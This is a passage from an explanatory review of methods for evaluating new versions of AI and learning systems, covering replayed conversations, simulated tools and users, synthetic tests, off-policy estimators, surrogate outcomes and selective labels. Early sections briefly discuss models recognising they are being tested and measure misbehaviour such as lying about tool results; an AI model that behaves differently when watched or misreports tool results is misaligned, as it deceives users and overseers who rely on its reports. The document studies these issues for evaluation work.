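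The copy recognised conventional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations lack these cues because everything except the last reply is real. The low rates are therefore close to what one would expect from the design, but they confirm that the replay added few new cues. The second and third measures can't detect awareness that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning.

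### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as reading files, running programs or contacting servers. The evaluator can't restore all the systems involved to their earlier state, and letting an untested model act on live ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent.

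The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only versions of network services. A second model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to identify the real one. It chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of the additional resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

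An environment can seem realistic to a language model and still produce the wrong rates of misbehaviour, so the researchers also reran GPT-5.4 on its own sessions. It misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real data. This tests only the environment, because a new version may call tools that the old one never used, and the original session is then of little help.

### Public conversations as a substitute

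Outside researchers can't use a company's private logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public. They replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates in private traffic.

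The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. On the three models that Williams and colleagues tested with both sources, the average factor was 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for recent private conversations. Estimates from WildChat were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is far too unreliable for deciding on a single update.

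Errors were about 37 times larger for faults involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool results, than for other faults. Tool use and longer tasks are rare in WildChat, where about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

Public data allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four laboratories and had an OpenAI model check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models scored by both methods, the ranking almost exactly matched the ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations (a rank agreement of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

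### Synthetic test cases

Where no suitable records exist, a language model can write the test cases. Typically, it receives a document and writes a question that the document answers, along with the correct answer. A second model or a set of rules then removes duplicates, questions the document does not answer, and questions that are too easy. The document provides the ground truth, but the questions may not match what real users ask or how often they ask it.

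Filtering can introduce its own bias. Suppose two versions each fail on 100 of 1,000 questions, but only 50 of those failures are on the same questions. If the evaluator keeps only the questions that the old version got wrong, the old version scores 0% and the new one 50%, even though they are equally good. Filtering for difficulty is safe only if it does not depend on the results of one of the versions being compared.

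Synthetic test cases can rank systems in the same order as real ones, but this depends on which model writes them and which systems are compared. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compares questions generated from documents with human-written ones. When Llama-4-Maverick wrote the questions, the two sets ranked language models in much the same order (rank agreement of 0.92). But in one case, GPT-4.1-mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%, and the correlation between the models' scores on the two sets was only 0.28.

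*AgentSearchBench* (2026) tests methods of finding a suitable AI agent for a task. Methods that search by meaning beat those that match keywords on both synthetic and realistic queries, but all scores were notably lower on the realistic ones. The synthetic results therefore ranked the two groups of methods correctly but overstated how well they would do on realistic queries. The ranking was easy to get right, though, because the gap between the groups was large.

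Synthetic tests have done worse at comparing systems that are more alike. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) studies systems that retrieve documents before answering. When only the language model that wrote the answers varied, synthetic and human-made tests ranked the five models quite differently, sometimes in nearly opposite orders. Each test had only 94 to 100 questions, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

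Synthetic tests can also favour systems that resemble the model that wrote the questions. In search, *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) finds that synthetic tests often overrate systems built on language models, especially if a language model also judges which results are relevant. GPT-4 gave higher scores than human judges and favoured systems and queries that resembled its own output. Training a system on GPT-4's text could therefore raise its score on a test written by GPT-4 without making the system more useful to people.

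### Simulated users compared with people

Testing a whole conversation requires someone to respond to each of the system's replies. A simulated user is a language model that does this in an assigned role, such as a customer who wants to return two items, until the matter is settled. Jackson and colleagues consider users harder to simulate than computers. Two studies from 2026 compared simulated users directly with people on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks for a shop and an airline.

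Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 tasks with the same customer service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier because they gave all the relevant details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained. For example, 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

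The simulated users also rated the service more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. People also often disagreed with the benchmark's automatic score, which checks whether the database ends in the expected state. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that were automatically scored as failures.

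The researchers tried to make one simulated user more realistic by describing these differences in its instructions. In a trial on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models that other teams had trained to imitate people did not eliminate the differences either.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the simulated user could move an agent's success rate by nearly 9 points, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They then chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, from zero to five successes in five runs with a simulated user. The agent's average success rate on these tasks was therefore 50% by design with the simulated user, and it was 45.2% with people in the United States.

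The averages are similar, but the errors at individual levels of simulated success are large. On tasks where the agent failed all five runs with the simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded in three of the five simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Part of the first gap is probably a selection effect, because tasks chosen for five failures in a row will tend to go better on any new attempt. Selection is less likely to explain the second gap.

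The simulated user also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The average gap between real and simulated success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An evaluator relying on simulated users could easily miss an update that makes the service worse for AAVE speakers.

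Neither study tested whether evaluation with simulated users ranks different versions correctly. An error that shifts both versions' scores equally would not affect the comparison. But if an update teaches the agent to handle vague or impatient customers, a simulated user who is never vague or impatient will show little of that improvement.

Evidence from other tasks is more favourable. *SimulatorArena* (2025) uses 909 conversations in which people worked with AI assistants on mathematics tutoring or writing documents. When simulated users received a profile of a real user's background and writing style, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings. Simulated users with this level of agreement could still easily misjudge which of two similar versions is better.

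Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### Testing the tests of simulated users

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested four sets of proposed scores for how realistic a simulated user is. The researchers deliberately made simulated users worse in ten ways, such as having them approve broken work, favour a particular agent or forget the real user's requirements. A good score should fall in each case.

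Three of the sets detected five or six of the ten defects. The fourth, based on the behaviour index of Zhou, Sun and colleagues, detected none. All four missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking. One set nearly always gave higher scores to groups of users who approved broken work than to normal groups, perhaps because agreeable users rarely contradict their instructions.

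Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built a new set of scores that detected all ten defects, but they also designed the defects, so the test favoured their scores. Their scores for group behaviour also went up when simulated users quit too early. Simulated users without this defect talked for longer than real people, so quitting early made them look more realistic. The researchers also applied the new scores to six simulators, using 351 real sessions, and found that no simulator was best at both ranking agents and imitating people.

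### Simulated customers in past experiments

Companies often compare two designs by showing each to a random group of customers. Past experiments with known results can be used to test simulated customers. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, used a language model to rerun 67 of Amazon's marketing comparisons. For each comparison, the model simulated 1,000 customers from the profiles of people who had taken part and predicted whether each customer would click on the old and the new version of an advertisement.

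The simulation and the original experiment had the same version performing better in 70% of cases. Always choosing the new version would have matched the experiment in 57%. The original experiments were so noisy that repeating one with real customers would produce the same result only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% match is not clear evidence that the simulation can identify the better version. When they sorted the results into "launch", "harmful" and "inconclusive", simulation and experiment matched in 41% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing.

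The simulated customers also reacted far too strongly to small changes. To correct this, the researchers simulated a period before each experiment, compared the simulated clicks with the real ones, and used the comparison to adjust the later results. Across 16 experiments, this reduced the squared error about 77-fold. But most real effects were tiny, so shrinking every estimate towards zero would greatly reduce the error even if the simulated results were unrelated to which version was better.

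Simulated users can also underestimate an effect. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) used an archive of experiments from the website Upworthy and found that a language model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Calibrating them against human answers closed the gap. No fixed correction would have worked for both Amazon and Upworthy, so the evaluator needs some human results from a comparable setting.

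Persson's method does not require the model to answer exactly as people do, but it does require two weaker conditions. The model's answers must reflect everything about the change that affects people's answers, and the relation between the model's answers and people's answers must be the same in the calibration data as in the new case. The first condition would fail if people liked an update for a reason that did not affect the model's answers.

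### What statistical methods can guarantee

As with simulators, generating more synthetic data does not bring the synthetic result closer to the real one. A valid confidence interval has to allow for the gap between them, and information about that gap can only come from real data or from an assumption.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) uses earlier tasks to estimate the gap between simulated and real gains. Suppose a company knows the simulated and real gains from 19 earlier updates, and the real gain minus the simulated gain ranged from −3 to +1 points. If the latest update shows a simulated gain of 4 points, the 90% interval for its real gain is 1 to 5 points.

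The reasoning is simple. If the new gap is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the smallest and a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. It therefore lies between the earlier extremes with a probability of 90%. In general, for *T* earlier tasks and an error rate α, the interval is

$$\left[\,\tilde{\theta} + \hat{\Delta}_{(k_L)},\;\; \tilde{\theta} + \hat{\Delta}_{(k_U)}\right], \qquad k_L = \left\lfloor (T+1)\tfrac{\alpha}{2} \right\rfloor, \quad k_U = \left\lceil (T+1)\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right) \right\rceil$$

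where θ̃ is the synthetic result and Δ̂<sub>(*k*)</sub> is the *k*-th smallest of the earlier gaps. A 95% interval takes at least 39 earlier tasks. The interval covers the result that a real test of the usual kind would give. Covering the true value behind that result requires a wider one.

Tan and Zrnic tried this on 73 chatbots from Chatbot Arena. A model trained to predict the users' votes supplied the synthetic data. Treating its predictions as real votes gave 90% intervals that contained the real win rate for only 19% of the chatbots. The corrected intervals contained it for 91.8% and were typically 3.2 percentage points wide. The intervals for the true win rate were wider, typically 6.7 points, and contained the observed rate for all 73.

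The method assumes exchangeability: the new task could have come at any point in the series without changing the probabilities. Successive versions of a learning system may well violate this. For example, a system that trains with simulated users may learn to please them specifically, and the gap between simulated and real gains would then grow with every update. The evaluator can give recent updates more weight, but the guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on how badly the assumption fails. Even when the assumption holds, the 90% applies to updates overall, not to each kind of update.

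Another method needs no assumption about the synthetic data, but it does need real data from the current comparison. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, run the same statistical test three times. With an error rate of 5% and an extra tolerance of 2%, the evaluator declares the new version better if either of these conditions holds:

- The real cases alone show an improvement at the 5% level.
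- The real and synthetic cases together show one at the 5% level, and the real cases alone show one at the 7% level.

If the real cases are independent random draws from the field, the method declares a nonexistent improvement at most 7% of the time, however misleading the synthetic cases are. This safeguard also limits the benefit, because the method can't detect a real improvement more often than a test of the real cases alone at the 7% level would. In the earlier example, accuracy rose from 90% to 92%, and both versions were tested on the same 600 real cases. A one-sided test of those cases detects the improvement about 64% of the time at the 5% level and about 70% of the time at the 7% level, so adding synthetic cases can't raise the chance of detection above about 70%, however many there are or how good they are.

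## Estimating a new version's results from logged and delayed outcomes

Replayed conversations and simulated users leave out the real consequences of a system's actions. A deployed system's log records these consequences, but only for the actions that the old version took. If a customer service system offered an unhappy customer a voucher, the log shows whether that customer came back, but not whether they would have come back after a refund. Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate how a new version would have performed.

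Each log entry must record the situation *x*, the action *a*, the old version's probability of choosing that action, and the result *r*. The method works only if the old version's choices were partly random, so that similar situations sometimes led to different actions.

### The three main estimators

Inverse propensity weighting is importance weighting applied to actions:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

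Here π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that a version takes action *a* in situation *x*. Suppose the old version gave a refund in 20% of cases and a voucher in 80%, and the new one would give refunds in 60% and vouchers in 40%. Each logged refund then gets a weight of 3 and each voucher a weight of 0.5. In 1,000 cases, 100 of the 200 customers with refunds came back, as did 240 of the 800 with vouchers, so 34% came back overall. The estimate for the new version is (3 × 100 + 0.5 × 240) / 1,000, or 42%.

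This estimate is unbiased if the recorded probabilities are correct and the old version had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. But it can vary a lot from one log to another. If chance had produced 220 refunds instead of 200, with the same return rates, the estimate would have been 44.7%. The self-normalised form reduces this effect by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

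$$\hat{V}_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With 220 refunds, it gives 42.6%. It has a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

The doubly robust estimator adds a model *r̂*(*x*, *a*) that predicts the result of any action in any situation:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x_i)\,\hat{r}(x_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat{r}(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

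The inner sum is the model's predicted result for what the new version would do. The other term corrects this prediction using the model's errors on actions whose results are known, much as prediction-powered inference corrects a judge model. The estimate is unbiased if either the probabilities or the predictions are right, provided the evaluator fits the model on separate data. Leaving out the correction gives the direct method, whose estimates vary little but keep all of the model's errors.

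Many logs lack the probabilities, so evaluators have to reconstruct them. *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) did this for tutoring systems by estimating how the difficulty of assigned exercises depended on a student's ability. A wrong reconstruction biases both weighted estimators. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) has the same weakness and a small sample. In its logs, using software tools heavily with everyone gave the best average result but harmed users with low literacy and high confidence in their own abilities.

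### Actions the old version never took

Suppose the new version would sometimes offer a free repair, which the old version never did. The old version's log would be the same whether free repairs bring back 90% of customers or only 10%, so no calculation on that log can show which is true. Inverse propensity weighting would require dividing by the old version's probability of offering a free repair, which is zero. The doubly robust estimator still produces a number, but its estimate for free repairs is entirely the model's untested prediction.

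The old version must sometimes have taken the actions the new one would take, a requirement called overlap. The average of the weights is a partial check on this, because it is about 1 when overlap is full. If the new version would offer free repairs in 30% of cases and the old version never did, the average is only about 0.7.

To remedy this, *Counterfactual Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* suggests showing some users random choices that the system would not normally make. But Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, expect a fully shuffled page of playlists to make Spotify worse for the people who see it, so the company can show it to only a small fraction of users.

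Overlap is especially hard to achieve with chatbots because a new version will rarely write the same reply word for word. Users also often choose the model themselves. A reader who likes short summaries may pick a concise model and rate it highly, and the log does not record that preference. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that such a log does not reliably give a fair comparison, but that two other sources together can. The evaluator replays each model on stored inputs to see what it would have written, and assigns models at random in a small experiment to learn how users score such outputs. The large log then only reduces random error.

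Their proof covers single replies, not conversations in which the user's hidden preferences shape later turns. It also assumes that the choice of model affects the score only through the output. The replayed outputs must resemble those in the experiment, so overlap is still necessary.

### How small a gain a log can reveal

Suppose a system chose among five actions at random, with equal probability, in 10,000 cases. A new version that always picks one particular action in a given situation will match the logged action in about 2,000 of them. Only those cases contain results of what it would have done. If it succeeds 2% of the time, the standard error is

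$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.0031$$

or about 0.3 percentage points. A gain of 0.1 points is invisible, because the 95% interval extends 0.6 points in each direction. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 154,000 matching cases, or 770,000 logged ones, even if the old version's success rate were known exactly.

More actions make the problem worse. With 80 actions instead of five, only 125 of the 10,000 cases would match, and the standard error would be about 1.3 points. If a task takes ten steps with five options each, a fixed policy matches the whole sequence about once in ten million tasks.

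Comparing two new versions on the same log can be much more precise. If they choose the same action in 90% of situations, their estimates differ only through the other 10%, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.14 points. It would be 0.28 points in an ordinary live test that split 10,000 users evenly between the versions. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) finds that offline evaluation can therefore pick the wrong algorithm less often than a live test, although its estimate for each algorithm is less accurate. The paper also builds the same advantage into live tests.

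### Offline estimates and later live results

In an early large comparison, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo used logs to estimate the results of 39 live tests of product recommendations (*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, 2018). The system ranked several products at once, and there were so many possible rankings that some weights were enormous. The common solution of capping the weights failed because keeping random error low enough to measure a 1% gain required a cap below 100, while guaranteeing a small enough bias required one above 10²³.

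| Estimator, with weights capped at 100 | Correlation with live results | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Capped weights alone | −0.15 | 64% |
| Self-normalised over the whole log | 0.24 | 33% |
| Normalised separately for each situation | 0.49 | 16% |

Capping makes the new version look worse because it removes weight from the actions that the new version takes more often than the old one. Normalising over the whole log restores the missing weight, but may give it to the wrong cases. In Gilotte and colleagues' example, registered customers are 10% of users and generate 10 clicks each with the old version and 12 with the new one, while everyone else generates 1 with either. The true averages are 1.9 and 2.1. If the cap removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, the normalised estimate for the new version is 1.8, so a real improvement looks like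 a decline. Even with the best estimator, only 56% of predicted improvements were real.

At Spotify, Gruson and colleagues compared offline estimates with live results for 12 recommendation systems and found that the two correlated well once they corrected for the old system's choices. One likely reason is that Spotify's system had far fewer options, about 200 playlists plus those the user had recently heard.

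*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ByteDance, studies a system that decides how much to pay users for watching an advertisement. The researchers trained a model on logs to predict whether users would accept the offer and finish the advertisement, and how much revenue would follow. They then compared policies by using the model to score them on users it had not seen. This is the direct method, which does not use weights to correct the model's predictions.

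| Change in policy | Offline estimate of change in profit per user | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| From single-step decisions to reinforcement learning | +9.0% | +7.7% |
| To a different learning method | −2.4% | −0.9% (no clear difference) |
| To a method that also learns from simulated users | +8.2% | +8.0% |
| Back to the method without simulated users | −8.6% | −6.6% |

The estimates are very close, but they are reconstructions for four pairs of policies rather than forecasts registered in advance. They also depend on overlap between the payments in the log and those the new policy would make. The logged payments varied randomly by up to 50% around the usual payment. When the researchers trained the scorer only on payments within 20% of the usual one, its error in predicting revenue was 30% inside that range and 99% outside it.

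The choice of estimator mattered too. A second method, fitted Q evaluation, also got the direction of all four changes right. But when both methods scored all the policies on the same set of users, fitted Q evaluation gave the last two policies nearly equal scores, +8.4% and +8.0%, although switching between them had reduced profit by 6.6% in live use. Zhao and colleagues' own method scored them at +7.9% and +2.1%.

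### Using old experiments to decide whether adaptation is worthwhile

A company that has only run fixed experiments can use their results to estimate whether a system that adapts its choices to each person would be worth the effort. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute of the Brazilian bank Itaú, does this with data from past randomized experiments. The researchers fit models on one part of the data and use the doubly robust estimator on the rest to compare several adaptive policies with fixed ones.

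In one of their artificial cases, a treatment raises the success rate from 10% to 80% in one group of people, lowers it from 80% to 10% in another and leaves it at 50% in a third. If the groups are equally large, giving everyone the same treatment succeeds 47% of the time, and choosing the treatment by group succeeds 70% of the time. Adaptive policies achieved most of such gains. When everyone responded alike, adapting was no better than giving everyone the better treatment.

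On real data, whether adaptive policies beat fixed ones varied by dataset. In an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the intervals for the best adaptive and fixed policies overlapped substantially, so the researchers saw no case for the added complexity. On 2.5 million records from Criteo's advertising, adaptive policies consistently did better. A job training dataset with 614 people had too little overlap to tell which was better.

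None of these recommendations has been tested in live use. Alves and colleagues ran the policies in a simulator, but it used the same response rates that generated the artificial data, so they call this test a best case. They also caution that off-policy evaluation scores a fixed rule, whereas an adaptive policy keeps changing after deployment. Their method is therefore more reliable for distinguishing adaptive designs from fixed ones than for ranking learning policies against each other.

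### Outcomes that arrive weeks later

So far, the log has contained the result that matters. When that result takes months, evaluators use early signals in its place, such as a week of activity for half a year of loyalty. A surrogate index combines several of them. The evaluator uses older data to learn a function *h*(*s*) that predicts the late outcome from early signals *s*, then compares its average between users of the two versions:

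$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{late}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\sum_{i \in \text{new}} h(s_i) - \frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}}\sum_{i \in \text{old}} h(s_i)$$

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) names the two assumptions behind predicting late outcomes from early signals. Surrogacy means that, once the early signals are known, knowing which version was used doesn't help predict the late outcome. This would fail if a new version of a coding assistant made programs harder to maintain but users accepted its suggestions as readily as before. Comparability means that the early signals predict the late outcome in the new data the same way they did in the old data.

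*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on Netflix's recommendation algorithms. Predictions from the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as 63 days of data in about 95% of comparisons. Much of this agreement would be expected anyway, because about 79% of the 63-day results showed no clear effect, so a method that never found one would agree 79% of the time. The first 14 days are also part of the 63-day average, which makes agreement more likely.

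The figures for launch decisions are more useful. Of the versions that would have launched based on the early prediction, 79% also showed a clear gain after 63 days. They included 65% of all versions with such a gain and none that proved clearly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing about a third of the gains is acceptable because running about 53% more experiments would make up for the loss, and shorter tests allow up to four times as many.

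Specialists from 15 online platforms broadly agree that early and late effects are usually in the same direction. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report this in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, based on a workshop with 26 participants. The participants also found that measuring the late outcome early often gives a signal that is hard to improve on. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies mostly continue only selected experiments for a long time, and they stop those with clearly bad early results.

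The known reversals often involve content quality. When Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users, most measures of activity were higher after a month but lower after two years. When it sent fewer and more relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. An evaluator who relied on the first month's results would have made the wrong choice in both cases.

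Surrogate indices also tend to give confidence intervals that are too narrow, because predicted outcomes vary less from person to person than real ones and the intervals don't account for the chance that surrogacy or comparability fails. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, although even a few such experiments can show whether an early signal is reliable. Long experiments are difficult for a system that keeps learning, because the version changes during the test.

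### Early signals that rank actions backwards

A signal can be positively correlated with the outcome across users and still be highest for the action with the worst outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose people who click on a message are more likely to buy something. A misleading headline could attract clicks from people who leave without buying, so the message with the most clicks could produce the fewest sales.

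Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, met this problem at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local services. Its system learned which push notification to send to each user. The company cared about conversions, such as a booking, within 30 days, but trained the system on a signal from the same day. The researchers propose five checks, in this order, before anyone trusts an estimated gain:

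1. Does the early signal rank the actions in the same order as the final outcome?
2. Does a personalised policy do better than sending everyone the best single message?
3. Does the signal arrive often enough for the system to learn from it?
4. Are the confidence intervals correct, and is the log large enough to show the expected gain?
5. How long must a live test run before it can give an answer?

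They demonstrated the ranking check on artificial data with a known answer. The actions had conversion rates from 10% to 30%. Within each action, users who converted had a stronger early signal, but the actions with the lowest conversion rates raised everyone's signal the most. The correlation between signal and outcome was +0.77 across users but −1.0 across actions, so the signal ranked the actions in exactly the reverse order. A system that maximised the signal chose the worst action, whose 10% conversion rate was half the 20% from random choice and a third of the best action's 30%.

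The check can fail. In a test on real forest data, the researchers used a classifier's confidence as the signal and gradually distorted it by giving rare forest types more weight in training. At one step, the policy was 27% less accurate than always naming the most common type, but the correlation was still +0.32 across cases and +0.21 across actions. The correlation across actions turned negative only when rare types were given even more weight.

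To measure the benefit of personalisation, an evaluator needs to compare a personalised policy with the best single message. Lee, Dash and colleagues created data in which the same message worked best for every user. A personalised policy still beat random choice by 11.6%, because it had found messages that worked better for everybody, but it had no advantage over the best single message.

The third check is for how quickly the system learns, which a single offline estimate cannot measure. The researchers compared two signals that favoured the same actions, one available for every event and the other for only 10% of them. The system reached the same policy with either signal when it trained on the whole log at once. When it learned from the log event by event, it was 50 percentage points ahead early on with the more frequent signal.

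The fourth check is for a mistake that can make every candidate look significantly better than the current policy when none is. Evaluators often measure uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the log and repeating the estimate on each. The range that holds the middle 95% of these estimates is a valid interval. The mistake is to use an interval for their average instead, which narrows as more samples are drawn even though they add no information. With a correct interval, none of Thumbtack's candidate signals beat the one in use.

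Even a correctly calculated interval can miss the true value if the estimator is biased. On real clicks from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, the direct method gave a 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474% for a policy whose actual click rate was 0.420%. The intervals from the weighted estimators and the standard doubly robust estimator contained the actual rate but were about 20 times as wide.

Getting an answer takes at least as long as the wait for the early signal, the system's learning time and the wait for the final outcome combined. More users can shorten only the learning time. When the early signal took 14 days to arrive, the artificial system had not settled on a policy after 60 days.

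The evidence from Thumbtack is weak, as Lee, Dash and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from five messages and one split of the data into training and test periods. Ranking the messages by the same-day signal put them in nearly reverse order, with a correlation of about −0.8, but a random ordering of five items would be at least that reversed one time in 15.

The team later used its checks to choose a signal and deployed it in a new live test. The policy beat random assignment by 43% in one group of users, but this finding was exploratory, and the test showed no overall business gain. The researchers attributed the lack of overall gain to the messages working about equally well for the users who produced most of the conversions. They did not randomly assign users to systems trained on the chosen signal or the same-day signal, which would have been the decisive test.

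## When the system's own decisions hide or change the outcomes

A marketplace can send different messages to different users and see how they respond, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. A hospital that treats a patient after a warning changes the outcome and never learns what would have happened without the treatment. Hidden or changed outcomes can make a better version of a system look worse than the one it replaces.

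### Outcomes that exist only for approved cases

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem of hidden outcomes. In its bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, hiring, child welfare and content moderation. Approved cases are not a random sample, because someone chose them for looking safe. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misstates the models' accuracy across all applicants.

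D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes running into this problem while advising a small-loans company. When the model would have rejected an applicant whom the loan officers approved, the company could use repayment records to check who was right. It couldn't do this when the model would have approved an applicant whom the officers rejected, because no loan was made and there was no repayment to record.

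Suppose the old version of a lender's system approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 540 repay and 60 default. The new version, run on the same applications, would refuse 40 of those 600, including 25 who defaulted and 15 who repaid, for a net gain of 10 correct decisions. But it would also approve 90 applicants whom the old version refused. The new version would be ahead by 100 correct decisions if all 90 had repaid, and behind by 80 if all had defaulted. From the log alone, Δ could therefore be anywhere from −8 to +10 points.

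Propensity weighting can sometimes narrow this range, but only if the lender sometimes approved similar applicants and the log holds everything that influenced the decision. If a judge saw something that nobody recorded, the data generally give only a range of possible answers (*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, 2026). *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even with complete records, because experts may always refuse a certain kind of case, which leaves no outcomes to weight. It suggests using the experts' consistency to fill in the missing outcomes. That may help with training, but an evaluator who treated the experts' refusals as correct would penalize any version that had learned to make better decisions than the experts.

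### Random exceptions and lenient decision-makers

The most direct remedy is to approve at random a few applicants whom the system would refuse. In the example, the lender could approve 30 of the 90 disputed applicants. If about 60% of them repaid, about 12 would default, but the uncertainty that the disputed group adds to Δ would shrink from 18 points to about 6. These exceptions also help the system learn. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of research on such feedback, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) warn that some groups can otherwise disappear from the training data.

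A lender can budget for a dozen defaults, but a court can hardly release dangerous defendants at random. It can instead use existing differences in how lenient its judges are. Suppose the court randomly assigns 1,000 cases to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and the strict one releases 700, of whom 84 fail to return. The evaluator takes the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all on record, and removes the 200 whom the model rates as riskiest. If 56 of the remaining 700 failed to return, the model has chosen better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

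This method, called contraction, gives no information about the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) generalises the idea by treating the choice of decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects who gets approved but not how they would behave once approved.

A live trial can measure the difference in accuracy between two versions, even though the lender still can't calculate either version's accuracy. Say the lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each version. The old one again approves 600, of whom 540 repay and 60 default. The new one approves 650, of whom 580 repay and 70 default. Random assignment gives each group about the same number of people who would repay. The new version approved 40 more of them, so it must have wrongly refused about 40 fewer. It also approved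 10 more people who defaulted, so it correctly refused about 10 fewer. The net gain is about 30 correct decisions, or 3 percentage points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues proved this result for human decisions with and without AI assistance, and D'Amour explains it. The result assumes that an applicant's outcome depends only on the decision, not on who made it or on what happened to other applicants. Counting all errors equally is also a choice, because a default harms the lender and a wrongful refusal harms the applicant.

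### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When a hospital uses a warning system, every patient has a recorded outcome, but treatment may have changed it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care, and the system flags 80 of them plus 80 other patients. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flags, is 80%, and its precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, is 50%. Now suppose doctors treat everyone it flags.

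| | Treatment has no effect | Treatment saves half | Treatment saves three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 | 20 |
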